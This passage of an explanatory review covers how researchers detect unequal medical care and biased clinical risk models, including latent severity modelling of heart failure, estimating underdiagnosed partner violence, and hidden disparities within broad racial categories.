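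Two things could explain why women die more often than men with the same score. The score may underestimate how ill women are, in which case a study comparing the sexes at the same score will underestimate any shortfall in women's care. Or women may be equally ill but receive worse care. Death rates alone cannot show which explanation is right, because deaths depend on both illness and treatment.

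Missing tests add to the problem. Following the usual rules, Ellen and colleagues scored any organ without a measurement as 0, meaning normal function, and 58% of patients had no liver measurement. A group that doctors test less often will therefore look healthier, as group B did. The score can also use a pulse oximeter reading when there is no blood sample, and those devices tend to read too high in people with darker skin. To address such problems, researchers have tried treating the severity of heart failure as unknown and estimating it together with any inequality in care.

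### A study that found almost no gap

Some comparisons do not find worse care for minority patients. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) examined which of 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis at a Boston hospital had a blood lactate test on the first day. Lactate helps doctors recognize septic shock. The researchers adjusted for organ failure, other illnesses, the source of the infection and other factors.

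Black patients had slightly higher odds of a first-day lactate test than White patients (odds ratio 1.19, 1.06–1.34). The odds ratios were 0.98 (0.89–1.08) for Hispanic patients compared with White patients, 1.02 (0.96–1.09) for women compared with men, and 0.96 (0.86–1.07) for people with limited English compared with fluent speakers. The intervals are fairly narrow, so a large gap in first-day testing is unlikely. However, women had about 6% fewer lactate tests than men over the rest of their stay.

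Chang and colleagues had found that Black patients in the same database were tested less, but they had not matched patients by risk. The choice of test may also matter. Guidelines for septic shock call for measuring lactate, and hospitals often measure it automatically along with other blood values, so doctors have less discretion. Coggan and colleagues cite earlier work in which racial gaps in children's scans were smaller for conditions with standard protocols.

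Pradhan and colleagues report excluding patients of unknown ethnicity, but they describe 14.6% of their final group as having no specified race. How a study handles these patients can matter. In Ellen and colleagues' data from the same hospital, 14.1% of patients with unknown race or ethnicity died in intensive care, nearly double the overall rate of 7.2%. Some may have been too ill to answer questions. Excluding them would remove many of the sickest patients, whose racial and ethnic groups are unknown.

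### Patients who never arrive

All of these studies include only people who reached a hospital. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have the same severe illness. Ninety people from group A and 60 from group B reach the hospital, which treats half of each group's patients. Its records show equal care, but 45 of the 100 people in group A are treated, compared with only 30 of the 100 in group B.

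The people who arrive may also differ from those who don't. If members of group B wait until they are very sick, those in the hospital may be sicker than their scores suggest. Equal treatment at the same score would then hide a shortfall in their care. Selection also happens inside the hospital, when patients are admitted to intensive care. A Swiss study cited in the paper on ventilation found that women were less likely than men to enter intensive care. The Swedish register cannot reveal such a difference because it includes only patients who were admitted.

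Researchers need a measure of illness from outside the health system to count sick people who never seek care. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2026), a study of dementia, uses a long-running US survey of older people to estimate when each person developed dementia, then checks whether they received a timely diagnosis. The survey can include people who have never seen a doctor about memory loss, as long as they agree to take part. The study compares people who are similar in age, thinking ability, other illnesses and difficulty with daily tasks.

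Surveys like this are expensive and suit some illnesses better than others. An interviewer can test memory in someone's home but cannot diagnose a heart attack that happened last month. For many conditions, researchers would have to examine a random sample of people themselves.

### Biased records as evidence about care

In 2023, Kadija Ferryman, Maxine Mackintosh and Marzyeh Ghassemi proposed treating biased clinical data as artifacts that can reveal the values and practices of the institutions that produced them. Developers usually see bias in records as a defect to repair before training a model, and the three argued that this overlooks what people can learn from the data. Under their proposal, researchers would investigate a gap in testing between two groups before filling in the missing values.

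In the lactate study, patients with planned admissions had 1.7 times as many lactate tests per day as otherwise similar patients, and those with private insurance had 7% more. Routine monitoring after surgery may explain the difference for planned admissions, but insurance is harder to justify as a reason for a test. A developer who filled in every missing result with a normal value would erase the evidence of both patterns.

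A trained model can also help researchers find such patterns. Coggan and colleagues trained one to predict which children the hospital would admit, and it had an AUROC of 0.970 by the end of a visit. A non-urgent triage score lowered the predicted chance of admission more for Black and Hispanic children, while an urgent score raised it more for White children. That is a serious fault in a tool meant to recommend admissions, but it also gives a hospital studying its own decisions a reason to look at how staff assign and use triage scores. However, more Black and Hispanic children had non-urgent scores, which alone could make the score more important on average for them.

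Biased records can hide unequal care as well as reveal it. In the first example, recording 20 severe patients as mild halved the apparent shortfall, so someone who studied only those records would have underestimated how unequal the care was. Researchers also need outside information to interpret a pattern, because several causes can produce the same one. Understanding a bias does not make the data safe for training, and a hospital that learns from its unequal admission rates may still need to train its model on a different label.

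### What a gap establishes about motive

A treatment gap at equal recorded severity means that one group got a treatment less often than other patients with similar records. If the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation. Such a gap is a good reason for a hospital to review individual cases, check how it measures severity and find the step at which care diverges. It does not show that the patients were equally ill, that the group treated less often got the wrong amount of treatment, or that anyone meant to treat them differently.

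Jung and colleagues demonstrate the last point by simulating police stops in which race played no part in the decision to search. At equal risk of carrying a weapon, Black pedestrians still had 1.6 times the odds of being searched, because the simulated decisions relied on observations that were poor guides to risk and more common in stops of Black people. The program that used cost to find the sickest patients had a similar effect without using race.

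Doctors' uncertainty can also produce unequal care, even when the doctors aren't hostile. *Unequal Treatment* explains that doctors combine what they learn from a patient with what they expect beforehand, and rely more on their expectations when the patient's symptoms are hard to interpret. Suppose two patients both have a severity of 8 out of 10, and the doctor expects an average of 4 for both. The doctor understands the first patient well, gives that information three-quarters of the weight, and estimates a severity of 7. The second patient speaks through a hurried interpreter, so the doctor gives the information half the weight and estimates 6. If treatment starts at 6.5, only the first patient gets it.

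The Institute's committee defined discrimination to include differences caused by such uncertainty, as well as by prejudice and stereotypes. A reader who takes "discrimination" to mean deliberate mistreatment could therefore misunderstand its conclusions. The committee found little direct research on how a patient's race influences doctors' decisions, so it relied partly on theory and on psychological studies from outside medicine.

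Coggan and colleagues attribute the gaps in children's admissions partly to subconscious bias and suggest training staff to address it. Their data are consistent with that explanation, but they did not measure anyone's attitudes or account for which doctors and nurses treated each child. If the cause is an unclear triage rule or a shortage of interpreters, training staff about bias may do little. The hospital could first check whether the gap is limited to a few clinicians or appears throughout the department, and whether it shrinks when an interpreter is available.

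## A statistical model that infers severity and unequal care together

Studies of equally sick patients rely on severity scores, which depend on the tests clinicians chose to order. In *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024) treat severity as unknown and estimate it together with the inequalities in care that distort the records. Their example is a patient with ambiguous symptoms who has traveled three hours to an emergency room. The long journey is a reason to suspect a more serious illness, although test results don't record it.

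### The parts of the model

The model consists of three equations for a disease that gets worse over time, such as heart failure. The first describes severity:

*Z*ₜ = *Z*₀ + *R*·*t*

Here *t* is the time since the patient's first recorded visit, *Z*₀ is the severity at that visit, *R* is how fast the disease progresses and *Z*ₜ is the severity at time *t*. Severity has no natural unit, so the researchers choose a reference group and scale severity so that the group's values at the first visit have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

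The second equation links severity to each test result, *X*ₜ:

*X*ₜ = *F*·*Z*ₜ + *b* + *ε*ₜ

Here *b* is the average result at a severity of zero, and *F* is how much the result changes when severity rises by one unit. The last term, *ε*ₜ, is random noise from measurement errors and day-to-day changes in the patient. Each test has its own *F*, *b* and amount of noise. If a test has a *b* of 35 and an *F* of −5, patients with a severity of 2 will average 25.

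The third equation describes how often patients visit:

log *λ*ₜ = *β*₀ + *β*_Z·*Z*ₜ + *β*_A

Here, *λ*ₜ is the visit rate, *β*₀ sets its general level, and *β*_Z is how strongly it rises with severity. The coefficient *β*_A is the difference between a group and the reference group at equal severity. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the visit rate, this difference multiplies the rate by exp(*β*_A), so a value of −0.69 would mean half as many visits as the reference group at every level of severity.

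Three kinds of inequality then correspond to different parameters:

| Inequality | What differs between groups |
|---|---|
| Patients arrive later in the disease | The average and spread of *Z*₀ |
| The disease progresses faster, even under care | The average and spread of *R* |
| Patients visit less often at equal severity | *β*_A |

Although nobody has observed severity, the model can learn how each test relates to it from the way the tests vary together. In the reference group at the first visit, the covariance of two tests (a measure of how much they rise and fall together) equals the product of their *F* values. If three tests have covariances of 0.48 for the first and second, 0.40 for the first and third, and 0.30 for the second and third, then *F*² for the first test is 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. Its *F* is therefore 0.8 or −0.8, and medical knowledge is needed to choose the sign.

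Once *F* and *b* are known for each test, another group's average results at the first visit give its average initial severity. Changes in the results over time give its rate of progression, and the timing of visits gives *β*_A. Chiang and colleagues prove that the model is *identifiable*, meaning that no two sets of parameters would produce the same pattern of data. Data from enough patients therefore determine the parameters, provided that the equations are right.

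### Why ignoring a difference underestimates severity

Test results are noisy, so a sensible estimate of severity combines a patient's own results with the average for similar patients. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and their average severity at the first visit is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. If a patient's tests indicate a severity of 2 and the model weights the tests and the group average equally, the estimate is 1.5 for a patient in group B and 1 for a patient in group A. A model that ignores groups would use the overall average of 0.5 and estimate 1.25 for both patients, which is too low for the patient in group B and too high for the one in group A.

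Similarly, when one group's disease progresses faster, a model that applies the average rate of decline to everyone will underestimate that group's decline.

Visits also carry information about severity. Here is an invented example with 50 mild and 50 severe patients in each group:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild patients who visit in a month | 20% | 10% | 15% |
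| Severe patients who visit in a month | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Visitors who are severe | 75% | 80% | 77% |
| Non-visitors who are severe | 33% | 40% | 37% |

Someone from group B who visits is more likely to be severely ill than a visitor from group A, because people in group B visit only when they are sicker. Someone from group B who doesn't visit is also more likely to be severely ill than a non-visitor from group A, because not visiting is weaker evidence of health in group B. A model that uses the last column for everyone will therefore underestimate severity in group B, whether or not the person visits.

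Chiang and colleagues prove that ignoring any one of the three inequalities has this effect on the group that the inequality disadvantages. The proofs assume that the groups are otherwise alike or that every inequality disadvantages the same group. If patients in one group arrived later but visited more often at equal severity, the errors from ignoring these two differences could cancel out.

### Tests on simulated patients

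The researchers then generated artificial datasets of 1,000 patients in two groups, so that they knew everyone's true severity. They fitted the full model and three versions that each ignored one inequality. The table shows the average error in estimated severity:

| Model | Underserved group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Ignores differences in initial severity | −0.89 | +1.02 |
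| Ignores differences in rate of progression | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| Ignores differences in visit frequency | −0.37 | +0.33 |

An error of −0.89 is nearly one standard deviation of the reference group's initial severity. Ignoring initial severity also made the estimates less useful for ranking patients within the underserved group, as the correlation between estimated and true severity fell from 1.00 to 0.72.

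Errors this large are unlikely in practice, because the simulated groups differed so much. The researchers drew the difference in average initial severity from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, so the gap would exceed 2.7 in about half of the datasets. The largest difference they report between real groups was 0.27. Because the artificial data came from the model's own equations, the simulations show that the fitting procedure works, but they cannot show that real diseases follow those equations.

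### Heart failure patients in New York

Chiang and colleagues applied the model to 2,942 patients treated at one site of the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system between 2012 and 2020. All had a type of heart failure in which the heart pumps out too little blood with each beat. The model used four measurements: the ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out per beat), blood pressure, heart rate and BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. White patients were the reference group.

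Black patients visited about 10% less often than White patients with the same severity (*β*_A = −0.11, and *e*^−0.11 ≈ 0.90). At the first visit, average severity was 0.22 higher for Black patients and 0.27 higher for Asian patients than for White patients.

The researchers converted these differences into years by dividing them by the average rate of progression, 0.62 units over 8.5 years. By this estimate, Black patients had their first visit 3.0 years later in the disease (0.22/0.62 × 8.5). The paper reports 3.8 years for Asian patients, presumably from unrounded figures.

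The gap is as large as three years because a modest difference in severity is divided by a slow rate of decline. If severity is equally spread in both groups, a difference of 0.22 means that a random Black patient is sicker at the first visit than a random White patient about 56% of the time. The number of years is also sensitive to errors in the rate. If the disease progressed twice as fast as estimated, the delay would be 1.5 years.

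The researchers also compared the full model with one that ignored all three inequalities. Accounting for them raised the estimated severity of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients and lowered that of White patients. The researchers then put the quarter of visits with the highest estimated severity on a "high-risk" list. Visits by Black and Hispanic patients were more likely to be on the list under the full model. The list has a fixed length, so these visits replaced others. It also counts visits instead of people, so a patient who comes often can appear many times.

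The study did not check whether the patients who moved onto the new list were more likely to die or need emergency care than those who dropped off, so it is hard to say whether the new list is better. Part of the change also comes from using race itself, since two patients with identical tests and visits can get different estimates if they belong to different groups. The race term in the colorectal cancer model was similar, and corrected for less complete family histories. Using race can improve the average estimate for a group, but a Black patient who came in early would be rated as somewhat sicker than the tests suggest.

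### When a test reads differently in one group

The model assumes that each test relates to severity in the same way for every group. Chiang and colleagues explain that without this assumption the model would no longer be identifiable. Suppose a test rises by one point per unit of severity, and group B's average result is half a point higher than group A's. Group B may be sicker by half a unit, or the groups may be equally sick and the test may read half a point higher in group B. If the baseline *b* could differ between groups for every test, both explanations would fit the data equally well, and data from more patients would not show which was right.

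Bias in a test would therefore appear as a difference in illness. Suppose the model used only one test, with an *F* of 1, and it read 0.2 points too low in Black patients. The true gap in initial severity would be 0.42, not the estimated 0.22. The estimate of visits would be wrong too, because patients who are sicker than the test shows should visit more often. If *β*_Z were 0.5, the true *β*_A would be −0.11 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.21, so Black patients would make 19% fewer visits than equally sick White patients, not 10% fewer. A test that read too high would have the opposite effect and could produce a false gap. With four tests, an error in one would matter less.

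BNP is a reason for concern. Laboratories measure either BNP or NT-proBNP, a fragment released along with it, and Chiang and colleagues converted both to one scale. *Biomarkers for the diagnosis and management of heart failure* reports median NT-proBNP levels from a Dallas study of people without major heart disease: 24 ng/L for Black participants, 30 for Hispanic participants and 32 for White participants. In a diabetes prevention trial, *Racial/ethnic differences in circulating natriuretic peptide levels* found the lowest levels in African Americans even after accounting for age, sex, blood pressure, weight and kidney function.

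The difference can be much larger in people who are ill. Among patients with another type of heart failure, *Race- and Ethnicity-Related Differences in Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction* reports a median of 460 pg/mL for Black patients and 1,244 pg/mL for White patients. The diagnostic threshold was reached by 73% of Black patients and 88% of White patients. Some of that gap could reflect milder illness among the Black patients, an ambiguity the model cannot resolve.

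BNP itself may be less affected. *Differences in natriuretic peptide response in self-identified white and black individuals* (Shetty, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2025) measured BNP and NT-proBNP in 80 healthy young adults. Median BNP was 16 ng/L in Black participants and 15 ng/L in White participants, and the difference in NT-proBNP was too small to distinguish from chance. An emergency room study cited in the diabetes paper also found no racial difference in NT-proBNP.

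Other illnesses can also distort the severity estimates. Kidney disease raises these hormones and obesity lowers them, so results will be misleading for a group with more of either. The model also treats low blood pressure as a sign of worse heart failure. If one group has more high blood pressure for unrelated reasons, its members will look healthier than they are. These errors bias the estimates in different directions, and nobody has measured their combined effect on the New York results.

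One remedy would be to anchor the model on a test known to work equally well in every group and let the other tests differ between groups. But showing that a test works equally well would require evidence from outside the records, such as the blood samples researchers used to check pulse oximeters.

### Straight lines, one hospital and what counts as a visit

The model also assumes that severity changes at a constant rate, but heart failure often worsens suddenly and then partly recovers with treatment. If more patients in one group first arrive during such an episode, the model would give them a high initial severity. Converting that severity into years would then make them seem to be at a later stage of the disease, even though part of their decline was temporary.

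The researchers fitted a version of the model to three years of each patient's data and used it to predict later test results. Its average error was 21%, compared with 32% for a separate straight line fitted to each patient and 18% for repeating the patient's latest result. Chiang and colleagues reasonably argue that prediction is not the model's main purpose. But because the model predicted less accurately than assuming no change, these results are weak evidence that its lines describe the course of the disease.

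The 10% figure depends on how the researchers selected patients and defined visits. The study included only patients with at least two ejection fraction or BNP results at least six months apart. This rule helped exclude people who got their heart care elsewhere, but it also excluded those who came once and never returned, so the study may understate differences in follow-up.

A "visit" in the data was a week with at least one of those two tests. If a Black patient saw a doctor who ordered neither, the visit did not count. So the 10% gap could come from Black patients seeing doctors less often, from doctors ordering fewer tests when they saw them, or from both. These causes call for different responses, since help with transport might bring patients in more often but would not change what doctors order.

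A newer method, from *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026), uses separate equations for when a patient visits and whether staff measure a particular substance at that visit. Both can depend on unrecorded characteristics of the patient, including ones that also affect the test result. The method was not designed to compare groups, but adding group differences to both equations would be a natural way to investigate the New York gap.

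All the heart failure results come from one site, where a patient's late "first visit" may follow years of treatment at another hospital. Chiang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis at several sites. Chiang's February CV (2026) lists no later paper on the model.

The four racial and ethnic groups are also broad, so each estimate averages over people who may have little in common. Dividing the groups further would leave few patients in each. Only 153 Asian patients had the three or more visits needed for the prediction tests.

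### Conditions that doctors often fail to record

Related methods deal with illness that was never recorded. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson studied intimate partner violence, which doctors correctly identify in only about a quarter of cases. Their method, PURPLE, described in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, estimates how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, even when nobody knows how common it is in either.

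The method assumes that the chance of a recorded diagnosis is

(chance that a patient with these symptoms has the condition) × (chance that doctors record a true case in this group)

Only the second part can differ between groups. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group. Of patients with bruising, 40% are victims of violence, compared with 10% of the rest. Doctors record half of the cases in group A and a quarter of those in group B:

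| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with bruising | 200 | 400 |
| Recorded cases among them | 40 (20%) | 40 (10%) |
| Patients without bruising | 800 | 600 |
| Recorded cases among them | 40 (5%) | 15 (2.5%) |
| All recorded cases | 80 | 55 |
| True cases | 160 | 220 |

The records suggest that violence is more common in group A, but in both groups the recorded rate is four times as high among patients with bruising as among those without. PURPLE therefore counts each patient with bruising as 4 and every other patient as 1, which gives 1,600 for group A and 2,200 for group B. Group B's total is 1.375 times group A's, which matches the true ratio of 220 to 160. The method cannot recover the true numbers themselves, because the records do not show what share of cases doctors missed.

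Shanmugam and colleagues applied this method to women in two sets of emergency department records, one from a Boston hospital and one covering 33.1 million visits across the US. They estimated that partner violence was 2.4 to 2.7 times as common among patients on Medicaid as among other patients. In the national data, it was 1.16 times as common among women from the poorest quarter of areas as among all others, and 0.87 times as common among women from the richest quarter. The uncorrected diagnoses showed no consistent trend with income, although earlier research had found more violence among poorer women. This suggests doctors miss more cases among women with low incomes.

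PURPLE relies on much the same assumption as the heart failure model. It assumes that patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have experienced violence, whichever group they belong to. If violence were twice as likely in group B as in group A among patients with the same symptoms, and doctors recorded half as large a share of group B's cases, the recorded cases in the table would not change. The true ratio would be 2.75, but PURPLE would still estimate 1.375.

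Shanmugam and colleagues prove that an error in this direction makes the estimated disparity too small, so any group the method identifies as worse affected is in fact worse affected. They consider this direction more likely, because a condition that is more common in a group is also more likely to explain any given symptom in that group. Their checks can detect some other violations, such as a symptom that predicts diagnosis strongly in one group and weakly in another, but not a constant difference like the one in this example.

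The method also assumes that doctors miss cases at random within each group. If they recognize violence mainly when they see bruises, bruising will look more important in the records than it is, and the estimates will be skewed toward groups with more bruising.

Another approach is to find a better label. HealthDay's *Multimodal AI Model Can Predict Intimate Partner Violence* (2026) describes a model trained on 673 women who had sought help at a hospital's domestic abuse center and 4,169 other patients. These labels don't depend on whether an emergency doctor recognized the violence. However, they miss women who never felt able to ask for help, some of whom may be among the other patients.

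### Estimating risk in people nobody tested

Selective labels pose a similar problem, since a patient has a test result only if someone ordered the test. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, estimate each patient's risk and the testing decision together:

*r* = *X*·*β*_Y + *U*

log-odds of a test = *α*·*r* + *X*·*β*_Δ

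Here *X* is what the records contain, such as age and genetic risk, and *β*_Y describes how each item affects the risk of disease, *r*. *U* is what the doctor or patient knew but nobody recorded, such as a lump. A larger *α* means testing follows risk more closely. If *β*_Δ is negative for a group, its members are less likely to get a test than other people at equal risk.

The data alone don't narrow down untested patients' disease risk enough, so the researchers also use how common the disease is in the whole population and assume that some characteristics, such as height, should affect testing only through that risk.

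The model was tested on data from 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large British research project. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. National statistics suggested a rate of 2% for all women of that age, so the rate among untested women had to be about 1% (0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × 1% ≈ 2%). Without the constraint that the overall rate be 2%, the model estimated that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts decades of research. Adding the constraint produced the expected rise in risk with age.

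The model also estimated risk reasonably well for women who had not been tested. Among those who attended a later visit, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk had a cancer diagnosis in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest.

The method depends on the outside figure being right for the people in the data, and volunteers for a research project may differ from the national average. The constraint also covers all women together, so an overall rate of 2% will not reveal whether doctors miss more cancers in one ethnic group.

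The estimates of *β*_Δ for Black and Asian women were negative, which would mean they were less likely to get a mammogram than White women at equal risk. But both confidence intervals included zero, because UK Biobank had too few Black and Asian women in this age group for precise estimates.

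## Comparisons of broad and fine patient groups

Most of the studies so far compare groups as broad as "Asian" or "Hispanic". Patients of Korean and Indian descent both count as Asian, although their diets, languages and common illnesses may be very different. If a model works well for Indian patients and badly for Korean ones, its score for Asian patients as a whole will fall somewhere in between and won't be accurate for either group.

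### Four broad groups and 26 fine ones

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, measured how much the broad categories hide. They used records of about 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital, where patients could describe themselves broadly ("Asian") or more precisely ("Asian – Chinese"). They sorted the answers into four broad groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and 26 fine ones. People who chose only a broad category formed a fine group of their own, and accounted for 92% of visits by White patients and 83% by Black patients, but only 39% by Asian patients and 9% by Hispanic patients.

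The study examined five risk scores. Two were existing formulas, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage (CART), which use vital signs and age. The researchers trained the other three on the hospital's records, using 64 facts about each visit. One predicted a hospital stay (about 45% of visits). Another predicted critical illness, meaning death in the hospital or a move to intensive care within 12 hours (6% of visits). The third predicted a return to the emergency department within three days (3% of visits).

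For each of these three models, the researchers calculated the AUROC, the missed-case rate, the false alarm rate and the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which is high when a model finds most cases without flagging many other people. The four broad groups, three outcomes and four measures gave 48 combinations, and in 34 of them at least one fine group differed significantly from its broad group. Brazilian patients, for example, had a lower AUPRC than White patients as a whole for all three outcomes. The model for hospital stays did worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and better for Salvadoran patients. *Using broad race categories in medicine hides true health risks* (Waldron, 2023) lists other groups that often stood out, including Russian, Cape Verdean, Korean and Southeast Asian patients.

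The researchers also compared how much performance varied across the four broad groups with how much it varied, on average, across the fine groups inside a broad group. The variation inside broad groups was larger for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and sometimes more than twice as large. Scores for small groups vary more by chance, which could have produced this result. To check, the researchers reduced the broad groups to the average size of the fine ones and repeated the comparison. The variation inside broad groups was still larger for the same nine combinations.

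### Why the scores worked differently

A shortage of data does not seem to be the main reason for the differences in performance between groups. The fine groups ranged from 250 Cuban patients to 117,403 White patients who gave no finer category, yet group size did not correlate significantly with any of the four measures for hospital stays and critical illness. The models also reached their best overall accuracy with about 30% of the data. For those two outcomes, NEWS, which was not trained on these records, did well and badly for much the same groups as the trained models did.

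One cause was that the outcomes were more common in some groups than others. Brazilian patients needed a hospital stay less often than White patients as a whole, so the model gave them lower risks. A larger share of those who did need a stay therefore fell below the cutoff, and a smaller share of the others got a false alarm. Pfohl and colleagues showed that such gaps can appear even when a model's risk estimates are exactly right, so some of the hidden variation is not a defect in the model. But AUROC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, also varied between fine groups.

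Rates of illness also differed between the groups. Diagnoses of an underactive thyroid were nearly three times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients. Black patients who described themselves as African, Caribbean or Cape Verdean had fewer long-term conditions than those who just chose "Black". Movva and colleagues suggest that the first group may include more immigrants, who are often healthier than people of similar background born in the US.

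Finally, the same entry in a record could mean different things for different groups. If nurses assigned triage scores purely by risk, a given score would predict critical illness equally well in every fine group, but within three of the four broad groups it did not. Coggan and colleagues' study of children's admissions raised the same doubt about triage scores. A model that gives the score the same weight for everyone will carry this inconsistency into its predictions.

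### Later tests on a heart-risk formula

The Boston study covers a single emergency department, but two larger studies have since looked at fine patient groups elsewhere. Both examined PREVENT, a set of formulas that estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke or heart failure without using race. The American Heart Association published PREVENT in 2023.

Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, followed 542,848 members of a health system in Southern California. They divided the average predicted risk in each group by the share of people who actually fell ill, so 1 is perfect and 1.2 means that the formula predicted 20% too much:

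| Group | Predicted risk divided by observed risk |
|---|---|
| White | 0.84 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 0.86 |
| All Asian | 1.18 |
| Southeast Asian, except Vietnamese | 1.04 |
| Filipino | 1.06 |
| South Asian | 1.08 |
| Japanese | 1.23 |
| Vietnamese | 1.23 |
| Chinese | 1.29 |
| Korean | 1.39 |

The range among the Asian groups, 1.04 to 1.39, is about as wide as the range across the three broad groups. American health statistics have also often merged Asian people with Pacific Islanders. PREVENT overestimated risk for Asian adults and underestimated it for Pacific Islanders. Pacific Islanders would make up less than 7% of a merged group, so the underestimate would barely affect the group's average.

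Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations Among Disaggregated Racial and Ethnic Subgroups*, studied 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California. They tested the equations using a calibration slope, where 1 is ideal and a lower figure means the equations predict too much risk. The slope was 0.84 for all Asian patients, but 0.73 for Chinese patients and 0.99 for Indian patients. For White patients it was 1.18. Slopes for the Hispanic groups ranged only from 0.95 to 1.04, but half of the Hispanic patients were in a leftover category called "other Hispanic".

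In this study, the spread among Asian groups was smaller than the spread between broad groups, and Yan and colleagues judge the differences in performance to be small. They also had to exclude 45% of otherwise eligible patients because of incomplete records. The three studies together show that broad categories regularly hide differences between the groups within them. For some tools and measures, but not all, these hidden differences are larger than the differences between the broad categories.

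Adding more measurements did not solve the problem either. A fuller version of PREVENT can include blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage and neighborhood deprivation. In Au and colleagues' data, this version brought the ratio for Asian adults close to 1, at 0.96, but lowered it to 0.63 for White adults and 0.74 for Pacific Islanders.

### Opposite patterns inside "Asian"

The Southern California data also show how one category can hide opposite patterns of disease. These are new cases per 1,000 people per year, adjusted for age and sex:

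| | South Asian | Chinese | All Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.35 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Ischemic stroke (from a blocked artery) | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

South Asian adults had more than twice as many heart attacks as strokes, while Chinese adults had slightly more strokes than heart attacks. A clinic that planned prevention using the last column would expect three heart attacks for every two strokes, which is wrong for both groups. The difference in heart attacks between the groups is much larger than chance would explain, but the difference in strokes is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

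Type 2 diabetes rates also varied widely among Asian patients in Yan and colleagues' data. The rate was 19.3% for Filipino patients and 7.4% for Chinese patients, though the two groups had about the same average age. The rate for Asian patients as a whole was 10.9%, compared with 8.4% for White patients, which suggests a slightly higher risk for Asian patients.

A hospital that records only "Asian" cannot recover differences between Asian groups from its data. If 10% of its Asian patients have diabetes and a quarter of its Asian patients are Chinese, the rate among Chinese patients could be anything from zero to 40%. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) calculates limits of this kind for 25,500 Asian respondents to a US health survey and finds lower bounds of zero, although the rate among Indian respondents was 11% according to the survey's detailed answers. More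 respondents would not narrow the limits. That would require asking people which group they belong to or making an assumption, such as that each group's rate lies within the range that studies have found in other populations.

### Combined groups

A model can also fail people who share several traits, such as older Black women, while its results for each trait look tolerable. Here is an invented example with 1,000 ill patients, in which a tool finds half of the ill older Black women and 85% of everyone else:

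| | Ill patients | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 411 | 82% |
| Older patients | 440 | 360 | 82% |
| Black patients | 140 | 105 | 75% |
| Older Black women | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 836 | 84% |

Separate checks by sex and age would show almost nothing wrong. A check by race would show a moderate gap, but the hospital might then look for a problem that affects all Black patients, even though the tool works well for most of them. Errors can also cancel out completely. If a tool overestimates risk for Black women and underestimates it for Black men, its scores may appear accurate for Black patients as a whole.

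*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* measured how often a chest X-ray model classified ill patients as healthy. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 cases, so chance does not explain the difference.

In smaller datasets, gaps between fine patient groups are often no larger than chance would produce. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) tested a model that predicts strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The share of strokes the model found differed by 1.8 percentage points between Black and White patients and by 3.2 points between men and women. Across the four combinations of race and sex, the gap was 9.4 points, but this was no larger than the researchers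 would expect if they assigned people to groups at random. The test data contained only 353 strokes, an average of 88 per group. The gap between the best and worst of four groups also tends to be larger than the gap between two, even if the model treats everyone alike.

### What fine groups cost

The main cost is precision. If a tool finds a share *p* of *n* ill patients, the 95% margin of error is roughly

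1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points if it is based on 1,000 ill patients, and about 11 points if it is based on 50. A result of 80% from 50 patients is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

A model described in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.82 for Hispanic patients and over 0.92 for Black and Asian patients. But the confidence interval for the 511 Hispanic patients ran from 0.77 to 0.92, so the paper draws no conclusion about whether the model performs worse for them.

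The number of groups also grows quickly when traits are combined. *Demographic subgroup-aware analysis of blood pressure predictive models* uses four racial groups, two sexes and five age bands, which makes 11 groups when each trait is counted separately. Adding every combination of two or three traits brings the total to 89. In *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, which combined age, sex, race and ethnicity, only 19 combined groups reached the researchers' minimum of 2,000 visits.

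Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Movva and colleagues made 312 comparisons for their main result. With the usual 5% threshold, they would have expected about 16 "significant" gaps even if the models had worked equally well for everyone. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each *p*-value (the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance) by the number of comparisons. This makes false alarms rare but real gaps harder to detect. With 312 comparisons, the margin of 11 points for 50 patients grows to about 21.

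### Borrowing information from related groups

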